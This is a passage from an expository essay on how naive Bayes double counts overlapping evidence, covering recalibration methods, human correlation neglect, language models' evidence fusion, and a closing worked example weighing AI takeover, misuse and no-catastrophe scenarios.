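Kuncheva and Hoare think their measure picked up how different the classes were overall. Classes with very different patterns of dependence tend to be very different in general, which makes them easy for any classifier to tell apart. Like the 1997 experiment, the test could not isolate the errors that dependence caused, so it neither confirms nor refutes the two-feature result.

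### Why the amount of dependence predicts little

Domingos and Pazzani found almost no relation between average dependence and the performance of naive Bayes. This is because their measure averages dependence over the classes and all feature values, whereas the dependence term shows that the error in a particular case comes from the difference in dependence between the classes in that case.

In an extreme example from Kuncheva and Hoare, who measure dependence on a scale from −1 to 1, an average of zero across two classes can hide very different situations. The two features may be independent in both classes, which makes naive Bayes exactly right, or they may nearly always agree in one class and nearly always disagree in the other, in which case it can do very badly. On the 23 real data sets, two standard measures of the amount of dependence had correlations of only −0.23 and 0.06 with accuracy.

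The amount of dependence does limit how much accuracy naive Bayes loses in simple problems. For two yes-or-no features that are independent in one of two equally common classes, Kuncheva and Hoare prove that naive Bayes can be wrong about at most three of the four feature combinations, and that its error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most 1.5 times the size of the covariance in the other class. In most of their simulated problems, the excess error was far below the maximum they derived, and naive Bayes could be optimal at any level of dependence.

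Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar (2001) prove in *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance* that the strongest possible dependence does not affect which class naive Bayes chooses if the classes are equally common and the first feature determines every other feature one-to-one. This is the case described earlier, in which all the evidence is repeated equally often.

Rish and colleagues also varied the dependence in problems without noise. Two features had ten possible values each, which made 100 combinations. The researchers assigned between 1 and 50 of these to one class at random and the rest to the other. Naive Bayes made no errors when the smaller class had a single combination, and its average error rate rose steadily as that class grew. The average dependence between the features rose until the class had about ten combinations, then fell while the errors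 kept increasing.

Rish proposes a better predictor of error, the information about the class that is lost by assuming independence. This is the information the features actually contain about the class, minus what they would contain if they were independent within each class. Dependence that does not help distinguish the classes can then be ignored. In the problems without noise, average error rose with this loss along almost the same curve whether the features had 5, 10 or 15 values.

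The results were less clear in noisy problems, where information loss was sometimes negative. When it was negative, naive Bayes overestimated how much the features revealed about the class, and Rish suggests that it may have counted the same information twice. In the simulations where one feature was a noisy function of the other, the average loss was never positive, yet naive Bayes still made some avoidable errors. Information loss therefore combines the evidence that naive Bayes misses with the evidence that it counts more than once, and these two effects can offset each other.

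### Errors that cancel

Stephens and colleagues built a measure of dependence directly from the difference between the classes. They made 12 problems with two yes-or-no features each, and some of the problems used the same probabilities in a different arrangement. For each combination of feature values, they compared the true probability within each class to the naive product.

In the five problems where naive Bayes estimated the class probabilities worst, the product was always too low for one class when it was too high for the other. In four of the five where it did best, the product was too low for both classes or too high for both, so the errors partly cancelled. In the fifth, the errors were already small. The difference between the two classes' relative errors correlated at 0.90 with the error in the final probability. The errors in each class alone correlated less strongly with it,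 at 0.77 and −0.59. The dependence term is itself a difference between the classes, so the difference in errors was expected to have some advantage. The problems were also designed to be varied, so they don't show how often errors cancel in practice.

Correcting for the dependence under only one hypothesis can therefore be worse than ignoring it under both. When rain keeps the neighbors at home on half of all days, naive Bayes correctly gives odds of 4 to 1 for a closed bridge after two reports. A friend who allows for the rain only when considering a closed bridge would compare 32% with 4% and get 8 to 1, while one who allows for it only when considering an open bridge would compare 16% with 8% and get 2 to 1. Stephens and colleagues found a similar effect in one of their three-feature problems. Joining two dependent features in one class without correcting for the dependence in the other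 made classification worse than with plain naive Bayes.

Errors can also cancel between groups of features. The probabilities of all combinations must add up to 1, so the naive product cannot be too low for all of them. For two positively correlated features, it is too low when both or neither is present, and too high when only one is present. With several such pairs, some errors usually raise the total while others lower it. Stephens and colleagues combined their two-feature problems into problems with six and eight features. More than half of the total error cancelled on average even when the errors within each pair reinforced each other, and up to 75% cancelled when errors also cancelled between the classes.

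This helps to explain why naive Bayes can cope with many dependent features, but it is an average over every possible combination. With two identical pairs of features, the errors reinforce each other in 8 of the 16 combinations, including the one where all four features are present, and cancel in the other 8. If a case contains several pairs of overlapping items that all support the same hypothesis, the dependence terms all oppose that hypothesis, so they do not cancel.

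### The order below first place

The errors that change the leading hypothesis differ from those that change the rest of the order. Across 19 of their larger problems, Stephens and colleagues compared how often naive Bayes chose the wrong class with how far its ranking of the feature combinations was from the correct one. One measure explained only about a third of the variation in the other (R² = 0.32). Wrong choices came mostly from cases with naive log odds near zero, but ranking errors could occur anywhere on the scale.

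With more than two hypotheses, each pair has its own dependence term. Kuncheva points out that correct classification does not depend on the order below first place. Suppose naive Bayes gives a patient a 60% probability of flu, 25% of a cold and 15% of pneumonia. The patient's symptoms occur together as often as independence predicts in flu and in colds, but twice as often in pneumonia. The correct proportions are therefore 60 to 25 to 30, or 52%, 22% and 26%. Flu still leads, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the error. But if a laboratory result rules out flu, naive Bayes ranks a cold first, although pneumonia is more likely.

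## Whether inflated confidence can be corrected afterwards

Recalibration can correct inflated confidence if the classifier has ranked the cases correctly. It uses past cases with known outcomes to find how often the hypothesis was true at each score, then replaces the scores with probabilities that match those frequencies. If double counting has changed the order of the cases, recalibration can't restore the correct order.

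### What a correction can change

Suppose naive Bayes gives one patient an 80% probability of flu and another 95%. A correction might lower these to 45% and 70%. As long as the correction is increasing, meaning a higher score always becomes a higher probability, the second patient still ranks above the first. This is true of every pair of patients, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

After recalibration, the first patient's probability of flu falls below 50%, so flu is no longer the leading hypothesis. Recalibration can therefore correct some wrong choices, just as moving the cutoff did for the 8-of-25 concept. But in the 2-of-3 concept with one feature counted three times, a non-member scored higher than a member, and any correction that is an increasing function of the score keeps them in that order.

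*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit using the two parts of the Brier score, calibration loss and refinement loss. A correction that uses only the classifier's output can reduce calibration loss but never refinement loss. It can increase refinement loss if it gives different scores the same probability.

In practice, correcting a classifier's confidence tends to have little effect on which class it chooses. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, applied five kinds of correction to 21 classifiers, including naive Bayes. On average, each correction changed AUC by less than 1%, and the largest average gain in accuracy was about 0.008%. These averages include many classifiers that needed little correction, so they may hide larger effects on naive Bayes.

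### Three ways to fit a correction

*Platt scaling* fits a sigmoid. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores can be any positive or negative number. It has three steps:

1. Set aside cases with known outcomes that the classifier did not train on.
2. Run the classifier on these cases and record each score, s.
3. Choose the constants a and c that make the observed outcomes most probable under the formula

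corrected log odds = a × s + c

The constant a stretches or shrinks the scores, and c shifts them all by the same amount. Both must be fitted on cases the classifier was not trained on, because it may separate its training cases perfectly, which would make complete confidence look justified.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It lists the outcomes in order of score and averages neighbors that are in the wrong order. Suppose six cases, ordered from lowest score to highest, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so both become 1/2. The fourth outcome is still lower than 1/2, so all three become their average, 1/3. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

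This flexibility has two costs. Cases with different scores can end up tied, as the middle three do here, and the method can assign probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) reports that such zeros sometimes make the log loss infinite. (Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened.)

*Beta calibration*, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2017, is for scores that are already probabilities. If p is the naive Bayes probability, the formula is

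corrected log odds = a × ln p − b × ln(1 − p) + c

When p is near 0, the second term is close to zero and a controls the correction. When p is near 1, b controls it, so the method can shrink the two extremes by different amounts. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to a × (naive log odds) + c, which is Platt scaling applied to the log odds.

### Why a sigmoid can make naive Bayes worse

Platt scaling works very differently on naive Bayes depending on whether s is the probability or the log odds. Suppose the priors are even and naive Bayes counts all the evidence twice:

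| Correct probability | Correct log odds | Naive Bayes probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 84.5% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99.99% |

(The log odds here use natural logarithms.)

If s is the naive Bayes log odds, Platt scaling can correct every row by halving s. No single value of a fits every row if s is the naive Bayes probability instead, because Platt scaling then raises the corrected log odds at a constant rate as s rises, while the correct log odds rise at a rate of about 9 between the first two rows and about 200 between the last two.

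Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found this kind of distortion in real data. They trained ten types of classifier on eight problems and plotted the actual share of positive cases against the predicted probability. The plots for naive Bayes had an inverted sigmoid shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in the middle. The plots for boosted trees, which are underconfident, had the ordinary S shape that Platt scaling can fit. Platt scaling still improved naive Bayes, but they concluded that isotonic regression suited it better.

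Kull and colleagues show that fitting a sigmoid to probabilities can also make a well-calibrated classifier worse, because no choice of the sigmoid's constants leaves the probabilities unchanged. Beta calibration leaves them unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. It also corrects exactly for k copies of one calibrated feature when a = b = 1/k and c = 0.

In tests on 41 data sets, beta calibration was significantly better for naive Bayes than a sigmoid fitted to the probabilities, by both log loss and Brier score. It also beat isotonic regression on log loss and did about equally well on the Brier score. One version of AdaBoost pushed its probabilities to extremes much as naive Bayes does. On a set of satellite images, the sigmoid raised this version's log loss from 0.041 to 0.053, whereas beta calibration lowered it to 0.040.

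### How much data a correction needs

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the number of cases used for the correction from 32 to 8,192. Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier. Isotonic regression can overfit small samples, but with 1,000 or more cases it always did at least as well as Platt scaling. Recalibration improved naive Bayes at almost every sample size, but not to the level of the best classifiers.

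More recent comparisons favor smooth corrections over step functions. In nearly 2,000 experiments by Berta and colleagues, the best methods for two-class problems were beta calibration, Platt scaling on the log odds, and the closely related quadratic scaling. On their largest set of two-class problems, applying Platt scaling to the probabilities instead made predictions worse on average. The experiments did not include naive Bayes, but the result supports using log odds.

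Manokhin and Grønhaug found that beta calibration reduced log loss by 13.7% on average and improved it in 67% of tests, while Platt scaling reduced it by 9.75% on average and improved it in 50%. The largest average reduction, 14.2%, came from Venn–Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice, once as if the new case were positive and once as if it were negative, and combines the two results. Classifiers that already predicted well often gained nothing. The researchers had to set aside some training cases for the correction, so the corrected classifiers were trained on fewer cases and the comparison doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

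*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) applied beta calibration to naive Bayes on three medical data sets. It measured overconfidence by the calibration slope, which is the value of *a* that Platt scaling would choose for the log odds. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means overconfidence.

| Data set | Features | Slope before | Slope after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
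|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.182 | 0.172 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.117 | 0.108 |

Heavy overlap is unsurprising in the breast cancer data, because the features include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei. In the equal-correlation model, the number of features multiplied by the slope gives the equivalent number of independent features. This is between four and six for all three data sets, even though one has 30 features and another has 8. The estimate is rough, because the features are not equally informative and small samples can also lower the slope.

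The average predicted risk of breast cancer was 36.8%, close to the actual rate of 37.3%, despite the very low slope. The classifier was too confident that some patients had cancer and that others did not. These errors offset each other, so checking the average would not have revealed the problem.

### Evidence that one correction is not enough

Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Calibration Trees*, let the correction depend on the features. Their method divides the cases into groups with a decision tree, then fits a separate correction to the log odds in each group. Two cases with the same naive Bayes score can therefore get different probabilities, and the ranking of cases from different groups can change.

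They tested this on 32 data sets. With naive Bayes, the tree had significantly lower error than a single Platt correction on 27 data sets and significantly higher error on none. Against isotonic regression, it did better on 23 and worse on 3. On the chess endgames, where Domingos and Pazzani had found naive Bayes much less accurate than a decision tree, the root-mean-square error was 0.080 with the tree and 0.296 with either single correction. The tree helped support vector machines much less often, beating Platt scaling on only 9 data sets.

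The tree is itself a classifier, so it may learn patterns that naive Bayes misses for reasons other than double counting. Still, the comparison with isotonic regression suggests that much of the error in naive Bayes cannot be corrected by any single increasing function of its predicted probabilities.

### One discount for all the evidence

Another approach is to correct the naive Bayes sum before it produces a probability. The simplest way is to multiply all the evidence by one discount, w:

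log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × (log LR₁ + … + log LRₙ)

*Perplexed Bayes Classifier* (Carlos, 2015) replaces the product of the feature probabilities with their geometric mean, the nth root of the product. This sets w to 1/n, so all the features together count only as much as one average feature, however many there are. A more general version sets w to k/n, where k can be anything from 1 to n. In the equal-correlation model, k is the number of independent signals equivalent to the n correlated ones, so w is 1/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

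(Carlos derives the geometric mean from a different assumption, that each feature alone implies the same class probabilities as all the features together. The paper itself shows that such features would contain no information about the class, so the equal-correlation model is a better justification.)

If the priors are even, discounting all the evidence by the same factor doesn't change the order of the hypotheses, just as repeating all the evidence didn't. If every case gets the same discount, the order of the cases doesn't change either.

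Carlos tested the idea on names labeled male or female, with 6,354 for training and 1,590 for testing. The table shows the results with an average of about 24 features per name:

| Stated probability | Naive Bayes: names | Naive Bayes: correct | Perplexed Bayes: names | Perplexed Bayes: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 26 | 50% | 387 | 61% |
| 60–70% | 22 | 36% | 421 | 84% |
| 70–80% | 26 | 50% | 439 | 97% |
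| 80–90% | 42 | 52% | 300 | 98% |
| 90–100% | 1,474 | 88% | 43 | 100% |

Naive Bayes was at least 90% confident about nearly every name. Perplexed Bayes was underconfident because Carlos chose k to spread the probabilities evenly rather than to match the outcomes. When Carlos chose k using held-out names with known labels, the root-mean-square gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.064, compared with 0.164 for naive Bayes. With only six features, naive Bayes was already well calibrated, and the discount made its calibration worse.

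### Why the prior should keep its full weight

In these experiments, Carlos discounted the prior along with the evidence. This guarantees the same choices as naive Bayes, including any mistakes caused by inflated evidence. Double counting repeats the evidence but not the prior, so only the evidence needs a discount.

In the earlier example with prior odds of 1 to 20, discounting only the evidence gave H a probability of 24%. The naive posterior odds of 50 to 1 also include the prior. Applying the same discount to them, by raising them to the power 1/3.7, gives 2.9 to 1, or 74%, so H, the wrong hypothesis, still comes out as more probable.

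If the evidence is neutral, the probability of H should stay at its prior value of about 5%, but discounting the prior would raise it to 31%.

Platt scaling multiplies the classifier's log odds by a factor a and adds a constant c. When a is less than 1, the multiplication reduces overconfidence but wrongly shrinks the prior along with the evidence. If every case has the same prior, setting c to (1 − a) × log prior odds restores the prior to full weight. If the priors differ from case to case, no single constant can do this for all of them, so a has to multiply only the evidence.

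### Separate weights for each feature

When priors are even and double counting has made naive Bayes choose the wrong class, discounting all the evidence by the same factor can't correct the choice. In the earlier example, naive Bayes counted A twice against a stronger item C and got odds of 4 to 3 in favor of H. Any such discount leaves those odds above even. Giving each copy of A a weight of 1/2 and C a weight of 1 restores the correct odds of 2 to 3.

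Hong, Hosking and Natarajan (2002), in *Multiplicative Adjustment of Class Probability*, raise each feature's contribution to a power, or weight, fitted from data. They choose the weights that make the training outcomes most probable, and they expect the weights of nearly identical features to add up to 1. The prior has no adjustable weight, so it always counts in full.

On voting records, a version that limits the size of the weights reduced the error rate from 9.7% to 4.3%, so the weights must have changed the predicted class in at least 5% of cases. On average, about six of the 16 features had negative weights, so they counted against the class they would favor on their own. A negative weight can help by subtracting noise that two features share.

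Separate weights need more data than a single discount. On a set of only 148 lymph patients in four classes, the error rate rose from 12.8% to 14.9%, and to 19.6% without the limit on the weights.

### Choosing a discount for a one-off event

Fitting a correction for inflated confidence requires many similar cases with known outcomes. Hundreds of past emails or patients may be available, but a one-off event has no such record, so the forecaster has to judge how much the pieces of evidence overlap and reduce the confidence accordingly.

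In the equal-correlation model, this means choosing ρ. If ρ is 0.3 and one signal is too high by some amount, another will, on average, be too high by 30% of that amount. The next table shows how the answer depends on ρ when ten signals give naive odds of 1,000 to 1.

| Assumed ρ | Corrected evidence for H | Probability with even priors | Probability with prior odds of 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
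| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 38 to 1 | 97% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 92% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 6.5 to 1 | 87% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% | 15% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 9% |

With even priors, H is the more probable hypothesis at any correlation ρ. With prior odds of 1 to 20 for H, it is more probable only if ρ is below about 0.15. Raising ρ from 0 to only 0.1 removes almost half of the log odds that the evidence contributes.

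Even measuring the correlations may not show which hypothesis is most probable. In the groups of AI judges that Hossain and colleagues studied, the average correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. As the correlation increased over that range, the probability of H in the last column would fall from 55% to 26%.

When the evidence conflicts, the forecaster also has to judge which items overlap. Suppose the priors are even, five related items each favor H by 2 to 1, and one independent item opposes it by 4 to 1. The naive odds are 8 to 1 for H, and discounting all six items equally would always leave H more likely than not. Discounting only the five related items gives H a probability of 55% if their correlation is 0.3, but 44% if it is 0.5.

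## Whether people combine overlapping evidence as naive Bayes does

Economists call people's tendency to treat overlapping sources as independent *correlation neglect*. Naive Bayes also treats them as independent, but it gives every item of evidence its full weight, which people may not do. Whether people are overconfident depends on both how much they neglect the overlap and how much weight they give each item.

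### Estimates from overlapping reports

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained this, so the second group could work out the other three estimates and had the same information as the first.

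In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The intermediaries each averaged A's 12 with one of the other estimates, so they reported 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling the 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers the 9, and the same method works for the others. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because A's estimate has a weight of 5/8 and each of the others only 1/8. The median answer was 8 in the group with independent reports and 9.2 in the group with overlapping ones.

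Enke and Zimmermann had each person complete ten rounds and scored each answer on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 is complete double counting. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw independent ones. Tripling the payment for accuracy made almost no difference. But people varied a great deal. In a model that divided them into two types, about 17% handled the overlap almost perfectly, while the other 83% had an average score of 0.79.

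When the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5 before passing them on, nearly all participants corrected for it. Overlap was harder for them to handle than this simple distortion.

The experiment showed that double counting changed people's estimates, but it did not measure how sure they were. The change would affect a yes-or-no decision only if it moved the estimate across the cutoff. For example, someone asked whether the container held more than nine items would correctly say no with an estimate of 7.75, but wrongly say yes with 9.88.

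Double counting also makes the estimate less reliable than it looks. With weights of 5/8 and 1/8, the average of the four reports is only as accurate as an equally weighted average of about 2.3 independent estimates. Enke and Zimmermann's 2013 working paper shows that people who neglect the correlation therefore overestimate the precision of their answers.

### Four articles, one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested a more familiar kind of overlap in five experiments with 240 people each. In the first, participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group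 read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

The table shows how much higher the first two groups' ratings were than the third group's.

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source repeated four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with sources recalled before rating | +14 | +11 |
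| News articles, only people who had said different sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| Reports of a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first experiment, the repeated expert raised ratings by 0.61 standard deviations, and the two groups with five articles differed by only 0.12. Most participants could identify the sources afterwards, so poor memory does not explain the result.

It may be reasonable to become somewhat more confident when a source is repeated, because an expert chosen by four journalists may be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues used student essays in the second experiment to make this inference less plausible, and the result hardly changed. The fourth experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 40 people per group had said that different sources were more believable, and a real difference of six points could easily go undetected in groups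 that small.

By contrast, participants largely discounted the repetition in the bear reports when it was obvious that only one person had seen the bear. People may find it easier to trace an eyewitness report to its origin than to trace an expert's opinion.

These ratings have no correct value, so they can't show how overconfident anyone was. They also don't show that many people changed their choices. In the first experiment, the 13-point increase was about 23%, so the third group's average rating was near 57. That group already leaned towards improvement, and the repeated expert strengthened that leaning. Some individuals may have crossed 50, but the experiment did not ask anyone to choose.

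### Trading, investing and politics

Enke and Zimmermann measured choices in a second experiment, where 288 people traded assets in groups of eight. Each asset was worth the number the computers were estimating. In groups with overlapping reports, prices were too high when A's estimate was high and too low when A's estimate was low. The traders most prone to correlation neglect bought too much when prices were inflated, bought very little when prices were depressed, and earned less. Traders learned the true value after every round, so they had a chance to notice the mistake.

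*Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice* (Eyster and Weizsäcker, 2016) also studied choices directly, using pairs of investment problems that offered the same possible returns through assets with different correlations. A rational investor should choose the same overall investment in both problems, but participants made very different choices in the two.

As a simplified example, suppose an investor wants equal amounts of two shares, X and Y, but the only options are X and a fund that holds half X and half Y. The investor should put everything in the fund, because dividing the money equally between X and the fund would put 75% of it in X.

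Eyster and Weizsäcker found evidence that people neglect correlation, but also that they tend to divide money equally among the available assets. In their problems, returns are correlated rather than items of evidence, so the study supports the general claim that people handle correlation badly more strongly than the specific claim that they double count arguments.

The evidence from politics is less direct. Ortoleva and Snowberg's *Overconfidence in Political Behavior* (2015) presents a model in which people become overconfident because they underestimate how much their sources of information overlap. In a nationwide survey of more than 3,000 adults, overconfidence predicted more extreme ideology and higher turnout, as the model implies. But the survey didn't test whether correlation neglect had caused the overconfidence, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

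### People who move too little

Many older studies have found that people are too cautious with independent evidence. In the 1960s, the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards asked people to judge which of several bags a sample of colored poker chips had come from. Participants revised their probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as *conservatism*.

In an example from Edwards, one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips with replacement, getting eight red and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the correct odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. On the log odds scale, they moved only about a quarter to two fifths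 of the correct distance from even odds.

Conservatism could offset double counting, but a close match would be luck. In the equal-correlation example, ten signals had naive odds of 1,000 to 1 and correct odds of 6.5 to 1. A person who overlooked the overlap but moved only a third of the distance in log odds would arrive at 10 to 1, or 91%, close to the correct 87%. With ten independent signals of the same strength, the same person would still say 91%, when the correct answer is 99.9%. With 100 signals at the original correlation, they would reach about 10 billion to 1 instead of 9.6 to 1.

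With even priors, neither conservatism nor a single discount for all the evidence can undo a change in the leading hypothesis. But conservatism could help when the prior opposes the evidence. With prior odds of 1 to 20, the cautious person's 10 to 1 leaves the hypothesis at 33%, so the right alternative still leads. This works only if people give the prior enough weight, and Enke and Zimmermann found that they may not. In a version with 96 participants, they described the range of likely true values in advance. This information deserved as much weight as one computer's estimate, so the best answer after four independent estimates was 80% of their average. The median answers were close to the full average, as if participants had received no prior information, so they moved too far from the prior, the opposite of conservatism.

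People may be averaging evidence in both kinds of task. Apart from any prior, averaging is right for independent estimates of a quantity, but it is wrong for likelihood ratios, whose logarithms should be added. Someone who averages ten independent signals with likelihood ratios of 2 stays at 2 to 1, and so looks conservative. But a source that appears several times still pulls the average towards its own value. In the earlier example where item A counted twice against a stronger item C, averaging the three log odds gives 1.1 to 1 for the wrong hypothesis.

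If people average, double counting could damage their choices without making them especially confident, which is the opposite of the usual worry about naive Bayes. The ratings that Yousif and colleagues collected fit this explanation, since four favorable articles out of five would raise an average whether or not the sources were independent, but they also fit others. Participants may have given the repeated expert too much weight and the four independent experts too little, and an experiment without correct answers cannot separate the two errors.

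### Whether showing the overlap helps

Enke and Zimmermann reduced the error by giving participants a short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what that implied for their reports. The median score for double counting fell from 0.68 to 0.09. A more explicit instruction to work out the average of the computers' own estimates reduced it to zero. The average scores fell less, from 0.62 to roughly 0.25 and 0.33, so some people continued to double count. But most participants could evidently do the arithmetic once they saw the problem.

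Reminding people who the sources were did much less in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues. Participants who had to identify the sources before giving their ratings were still about as persuaded by one expert as by four, though there was some sign of a partial discount when the researchers removed the most extreme ratings. A later experiment, described in RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, made it clear that pollsters had gathered their evidence independently. People then found a true consensus more convincing than a false one, but still did not fully discount the false consensus.

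These results suggest that people need to understand how each source got its information, and that a list of names is not enough. Direct experience may also help. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect in Investment Decisions* (2023), participants who read a description of two assets' joint returns neglected the correlation between them. Participants who sampled the returns themselves changed their investments in the right direction when the correlation changed.

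### Language models

People increasingly combine their own judgment with an AI system's, and the two may draw on some of the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who wrongly treats the two judgments as independent. In the model, overlap makes the AI's advice less valuable and leads the person to double count what both already know. Asking a second AI system may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models and models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

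Language models also have to combine overlapping sources. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well they do this, using problems whose correct probabilities can be calculated. Two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source ranged from 0, where they were independent given the answer, to 1, where they were always identical. The prompt stated the prior, the reliability and the exact dependence.

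Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the correct probability in almost all of the 2,976 problems. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted overlapping evidence. The next table shows how much weight it gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
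| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Haiku gave too much weight even to independent reports, so double counting was not its only error. But the excess was largest when the second and third reports added no information. A fourth model, GPT-6 Luna, was conservative. It moved only about 28% as far from the prior as it should have on the log odds scale, which is within the range of Edwards's human participants.

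Opus and Sol ran with a reasoning feature that was off for Haiku and Luna, which may explain part of the difference. When Shao and colleagues told Haiku to answer without showing any reasoning, it matched the correct probability in 75 of 998 problems, down from 375.

They also tried telling the models to count each source once, using only its first report. This rule is correct under full dependence, where it reduced Haiku's excess rate of wrong choices from 2.0 percentage points to 0.1. Under independence it discards good evidence, and it made Opus and Sol, which had been choosing almost perfectly, wrong about 7 percentage points more often than necessary. A note that warned against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm, but it helped Haiku much less under full dependence.

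Real documents rarely come with a figure for how dependent they are. When Shao and colleagues replaced the exact figures with verbal descriptions, Opus gave an agreeing source slightly too much weight at a dependence of 0.3 (1.86 reports instead of 1.70). Less orderly material can cause larger errors. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a test called GroupQA, in which several paraphrases of one argument could outweigh distinct support for another answer, so repetition affected which answer a model favored as well as its confidence.

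Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how language models combine outside evidence with their initial answers. On arithmetic problems, the models gave those answers only 20% to 65% of the weight that Bayes' rule requires, so bad evidence can more easily overturn a good answer. But successive pieces of evidence had a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, which limits the damage from repetition.

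Models sometimes accepted bad evidence even when they could recognize it. Kawada and Kellis found that, on some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them separately. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models use cues about where evidence comes from. Shao and colleagues conclude from it that a model that can identify such a cue may still ignore it when it answers.

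## Double counting in arguments about AI catastrophe

Debates about AI catastrophe involve at least three rival hypotheses. In *takeover* (T), AI systems pursue goals of their own and permanently disempower humanity. In *misuse* (M), people use AI to cause the catastrophe. In *no catastrophe* (N), neither happens. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people (M) than about AI killing everyone (T).

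Each argument for one of these scenarios can be treated as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Someone who multiplies the odds by the full ratio for every argument on a list is therefore reasoning like naive Bayes.

The good results for naive Bayes give little reason to trust arguments about AI catastrophe that double count evidence. Many of those results concern the ranking of cases, and here there is only one case. A low average error rate is also less useful for a single decision than for thousands of emails. With three hypotheses, each pair has its own dependence term, so there are more ways to get their order wrong. Because there is no record of similar cases with known outcomes, nobody can recalibrate the probabilities or learn a better cutoff.

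### Two examples with three scenarios

Suppose T, M and N start out equally probable. Each of three arguments favors T over either rival by 4 to 1, and each of three others favors M over either rival by 3 to 1. The arguments for T all restate one point, and the arguments for M all restate another. A correct calculation counts each point once.

| | T | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (64 : 27 : 1) | 70% | 29% | 1% |
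| Correct (4 : 3 : 1) | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The order is the same, but naive Bayes almost rules out N, which really has one chance in eight.

Equal priors help naive Bayes rank the outcomes correctly here. If the priors are instead 5% for T, 5% for M and 90% for N, the same six arguments should give 16%, 12% and 72%, but naive Bayes gives 59%, 25% and 17%. T still ranks above M, but N falls from first to last. So when the arguments overlap evenly, naive Bayes can rank the two catastrophes correctly and still be wrong about whether to expect a catastrophe at all.

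The arguments for one scenario may also overlap more than those for another. With the same priors of 5%, 5% and 90%, suppose that five arguments for T, each with a ratio of 4 to 1, all restate one point, while two arguments for M, each with a ratio of 3 to 1, are independent. The correct proportions are 5 × 4 to 5 × 9 to 90, which makes T 13%, M 29% and N 58%. Naive Bayes multiplies T's prior by 4⁵, or 1,024, and puts T at 97%, although it is the least probable of the three.

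The next table allows for partial overlap by applying the equal-correlation formula to the five arguments for T, with everything else unchanged.

| Correlation among the arguments for T | T | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive Bayes) | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 1 (complete overlap) | 13% | 29% | 58% |

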